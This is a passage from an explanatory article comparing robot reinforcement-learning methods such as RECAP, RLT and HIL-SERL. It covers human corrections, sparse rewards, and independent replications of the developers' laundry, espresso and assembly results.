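The best evidence that a success mark can change how a robot works comes from a stricter laundry test of RECAP. A fold counted only if the shirt's collar was centred and facing up, and each attempt began with the shirt in a position from which the policy trained by imitation often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The test covered only one fault and one kind of starting position, so it doesn't show that RECAP could remove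 every fault as easily.

Amin and colleagues also found that a policy trained only on the demonstrations and corrections for T-shirts and shorts did worse than one trained on the robot's own attempts as well.

All these figures come from the developers. Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had practised, so the comparisons are weak evidence of how well the policies would work in new places. In separate runs, one robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another made espresso for 13 hours.

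The announcement and the paper are also hard to reconcile on espresso. In the announcement, Physical Intelligence claims that the success rate more than doubled. The paper reports a final rate above 90% and about half as many failures as before, which implies a starting rate of at least 80%, too high to double.

With RECAP, people still have to supervise the robot by marking outcomes, resetting the scene and taking over when it gets stuck. Amin and colleagues call its exploration relatively naive, because the robot finds new behaviour only through randomness in its own policy or a person's intervention. It also learns in batches, so a discovery may not affect its behaviour until the next retraining.

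### When a person takes over

When an operator rescues a failing attempt, the robot can practise later stages of the task that it might otherwise never reach. The correction also starts from a mistake the robot made itself, as in DAgger. In the ALOE experiments, Yang and colleagues also had the operators protect the phones by stopping an attempt when the robot was about to drop or damage one.

A rescue complicates the reward because the attempt may succeed despite the robot's serious mistake. Yang and colleagues mark the part before the takeover as a failure. RECAP instead relies on the value function to identify the mistake and on the positive label to teach the policy the correction.

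That positive label can be wrong, because operators may take over too late, choose a clumsy recovery or work slowly. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a correction is the best one. They find corrections most useful for fixing large mistakes and introducing new behaviour, while the robot's own attempts show which small variations work better.

Operators have less to do as the robot improves. On Yang and colleagues' phone-assembly task, the share of recorded frames under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0% over the rounds of training. But a company that adds robots may also have to add operators. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that training on corrections from more robots eventually stopped helping on two phone tasks and made a stool-assembly policy worse. The operators' limited attention is one possible reason, though the data also changed as the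 fleet grew.

HIL-SERL relies even more on corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced it as a version of SERL, the system from the USB experiment. HIL-SERL starts with about 20 demonstrations and trains a small policy while a person corrects the robot throughout. Unlike RECAP, it doesn't start with a large pre-trained policy, so nearly all the early successes have to come from the demonstrations and corrections.

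### Practising the hardest few seconds

RLT, another method from Physical Intelligence, applies reinforcement learning only to the part of a task that needs the most precision. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) tested it on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. The full tasks take 30 seconds to two minutes, but the parts that need this precision last only 5 to 20 seconds.

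For each task, people first recorded between one and ten hours of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues used them to train a vision-language-action model and to compress its internal description of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. They then froze the large model and trained two small networks during practice. The critic estimates Q, and the actor adjusts the movements that the large model suggests. The actor minimises

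$$L = -Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where $x$ contains the token and readings from the robot's joints, $a$ is the actor's chunk of ten actions, and $\tilde a$ is the suggested chunk. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the suggestion. If each unit of distance raises Q by $g$, the best distance is $g/(2\beta)$, so doubling $\beta$ halves how far the actor departs. The robot therefore explores near movements that people have already shown to be reasonable.

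An operator gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. During training, the operator also decides when the actor takes over from the large model, and can correct the robot at any time.

On the Ethernet task, the final policy needed a median of 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds at 50 steps a second), according to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). The copied policy needed 228 steps (about 4.6 seconds), and the people steering the robot needed 146 (about 2.9 seconds). Half of the final policy's attempts were faster than every recorded demonstration.

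This took only 15 minutes of robot data, but the training session lasted two hours because of resets and other overhead, and neither figure includes the demonstrations. Judging by the medians, the robot became about 3.5 times as fast, but Xu and colleagues report that the average number of steps fell by just half, so some attempts probably remained slow.

Practice sped up the demonstrated motion and also changed it. The copied policy often approached the port, backed away and tried again. After practice, the robot inserted the plug in one smooth movement, and if the plug caught, it pressed and wiggled it, though nobody had demonstrated the wiggle. A policy trained by copying the operators' corrections succeeded about as often as RLT but was much slower.

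Removing the penalty for departing from the copied policy's suggestions hurt performance more than any other change Xu and colleagues tested. This is direct evidence that the copied policy was still useful after practice began. On the hardest task, the screw, RLT raised the success rate from 20% to 65%, a large gain but still far from reliable.

HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task in the same study, even with 20 demonstrations and continued corrections. Charles Xu also helped create HIL-SERL, so inexperience with the system probably doesn't explain the failure. The robot made 50 decisions a second instead of the original system's 10, so the algorithm had to spread credit for success over five times as many steps. The setup also lacked the usual box around the workspace that limits exploration. The result shows that HIL-SERL depends on the decision rate and workspace limits, not that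 it generally fails at plugging in cables.

| | HIL-SERL | RLT | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | About 20 demonstrations | Pre-trained model, 1–10 hours of demonstrations | Pre-trained model, task demonstrations |
| What practice changes | A small policy | A small network that adjusts suggested actions | The whole model |
| Part of the task | All of it | The hardest 5–20 seconds | All of it, often several minutes |
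| What people do during practice | Correct the robot | Mark outcomes, choose when the actor takes over, sometimes correct | Mark outcomes, sometimes correct |

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises existing human-in-the-loop methods, including HIL-SERL, for using reinforcement learning for the entire task. RLT largely avoids this problem, but someone must identify the critical phase during training. A final round of training can teach the large model to make the handover itself.

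### Results from other teams

Several teams have rebuilt RECAP to compare it with their own methods. *ViVa* (2026) used a different pre-trained model for folding shirts, packing boxes and tidying paper rolls. Yang and colleagues tested RECAP on phone assembly, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested it on five tasks, including clothes folding. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | Imitation | RECAP | The team's own method |
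|---|---|---|---|
| *ViVa*, three tasks | 40% | 63% | 80% |
| Yang and colleagues, phone assembly | 55% | 70% | 95% |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, five tasks | 81% | about 86% | 97% |

RECAP beat imitation in all three, which supports the developers' main claim. It also lost to the testing team's method every time, but researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into a baseline. *ViVa*'s method is RECAP with a different value function, so its result supports RECAP's general approach.

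The gains weren't uniform. On phone packaging, *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a 75.0% success rate for RECAP and 79.2% for the policy it started from, a difference that could be due to chance with 120 trials each. The version of RECAP it tested lacked the special pre-training and had only one round of practice. It learned from 458 new attempts, whereas the paper's own method used 96 robots for most of a working day.

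RLT also improved results when this team rebuilt it, though the gain was smaller than in the original study. It raised the success rate on a phone-charging task from 60.0% to 75.8%. The team trained it on one robot and tested it on two others of the same type, so part of the difficulty was moving to a new robot.

Yang and colleagues also contradict one of RECAP's original comparisons. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) gives actions with a higher advantage more weight in training instead of labelling them, as RECAP does. Amin and colleagues found that AWR had far lower throughput than RECAP, but in Yang and colleagues' test, AWR succeeded in 80% of trials and RECAP in 70%. With 60 trials per method, this difference could also be due to chance.

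Their more serious objection is that the value function learns from attempts by people and several older policies, so it estimates how well a mixture of them would do from a given state. It may therefore give a high value to a state from which a skilled operator can recover but the current robot can't. In one recording, such a value function gave a high advantage to a gripper that had closed on nothing. ALOE instead estimates the value of the current policy's actions, which is harder to do stably but removes much of this mismatch.

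None of these tests repeats the original laundry or espresso experiments with Physical Intelligence's own model. *RePO-VLA* (2026) reports that the official code and trained models were unavailable when it was submitted. Its researchers adapted an open-source reproduction to another robot and explicitly declined to name a winner, because the two methods learned from different kinds of data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoids in shops, using a model with a different structure. HIL-SERL is easier to check because its code is public, and *ReF-HIL* (2026) runs it as a baseline on five real tasks.

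The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites RECAP as a sign that reinforcement learning from robots doing their jobs has become practical at scale. This is reasonable for companies with many robots and people to supervise them, but premature for a small workshop, since the independent tests show smaller and less consistent gains than the original tests.

### From replacing the reward to making it usable

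*Learning from Fleet Experience* separates the contributions of demonstrations, corrections and practice unusually well. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 36.3% of the time, averaged over the five tasks. Corrections raised this to 81.0%, and practice with the team's own method raised it to 97.3%. During practice, people only marked attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene.

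The method used those marks to decide what to copy. It stored the robots' successful attempts and compared them with the last few seconds before each failure. When a successful attempt had passed through a similar situation, the method copied that part of the attempt more often. With 16 robots on phone packaging, removing this comparison cut the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%. During this stage, the policy learned only from robots' actions, and a sparse reward determined which actions were worth learning.

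The final policies also beat the six human operators, who succeeded in about 81% of trials. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because three of the tasks counted a pause of more than eight seconds as a failure. Still, the result is evidence that a robot can become more reliable than its teachers by copying its own successes. But more practice doesn't always help. With only eight robots, two of the policies ended up worse than they started.

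A robot that succeeds in 36% of its attempts can learn from a sparse reward, and demonstrations can get it to that level. They also remove much of the reason to write a shaped reward, which avoids the mistakes people make when writing one. RECAP still needs a reward, but it can use one of the simplest available because people have already shown the robot roughly what to do.

The reward also still depends on human judgement. RECAP can't correct a fault that its annotators overlook, and it may reinforce one that saves time.

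Scoring a task can be easier than demonstrating it. To teach the stricter fold by imitation, people would have had to record more shirts with the collar in the right place. RECAP instead needed 1,200 attempts by the robot and a person to check the collar after each one. Those checks helped only because the robot could already fold a shirt, which it had learned from people.
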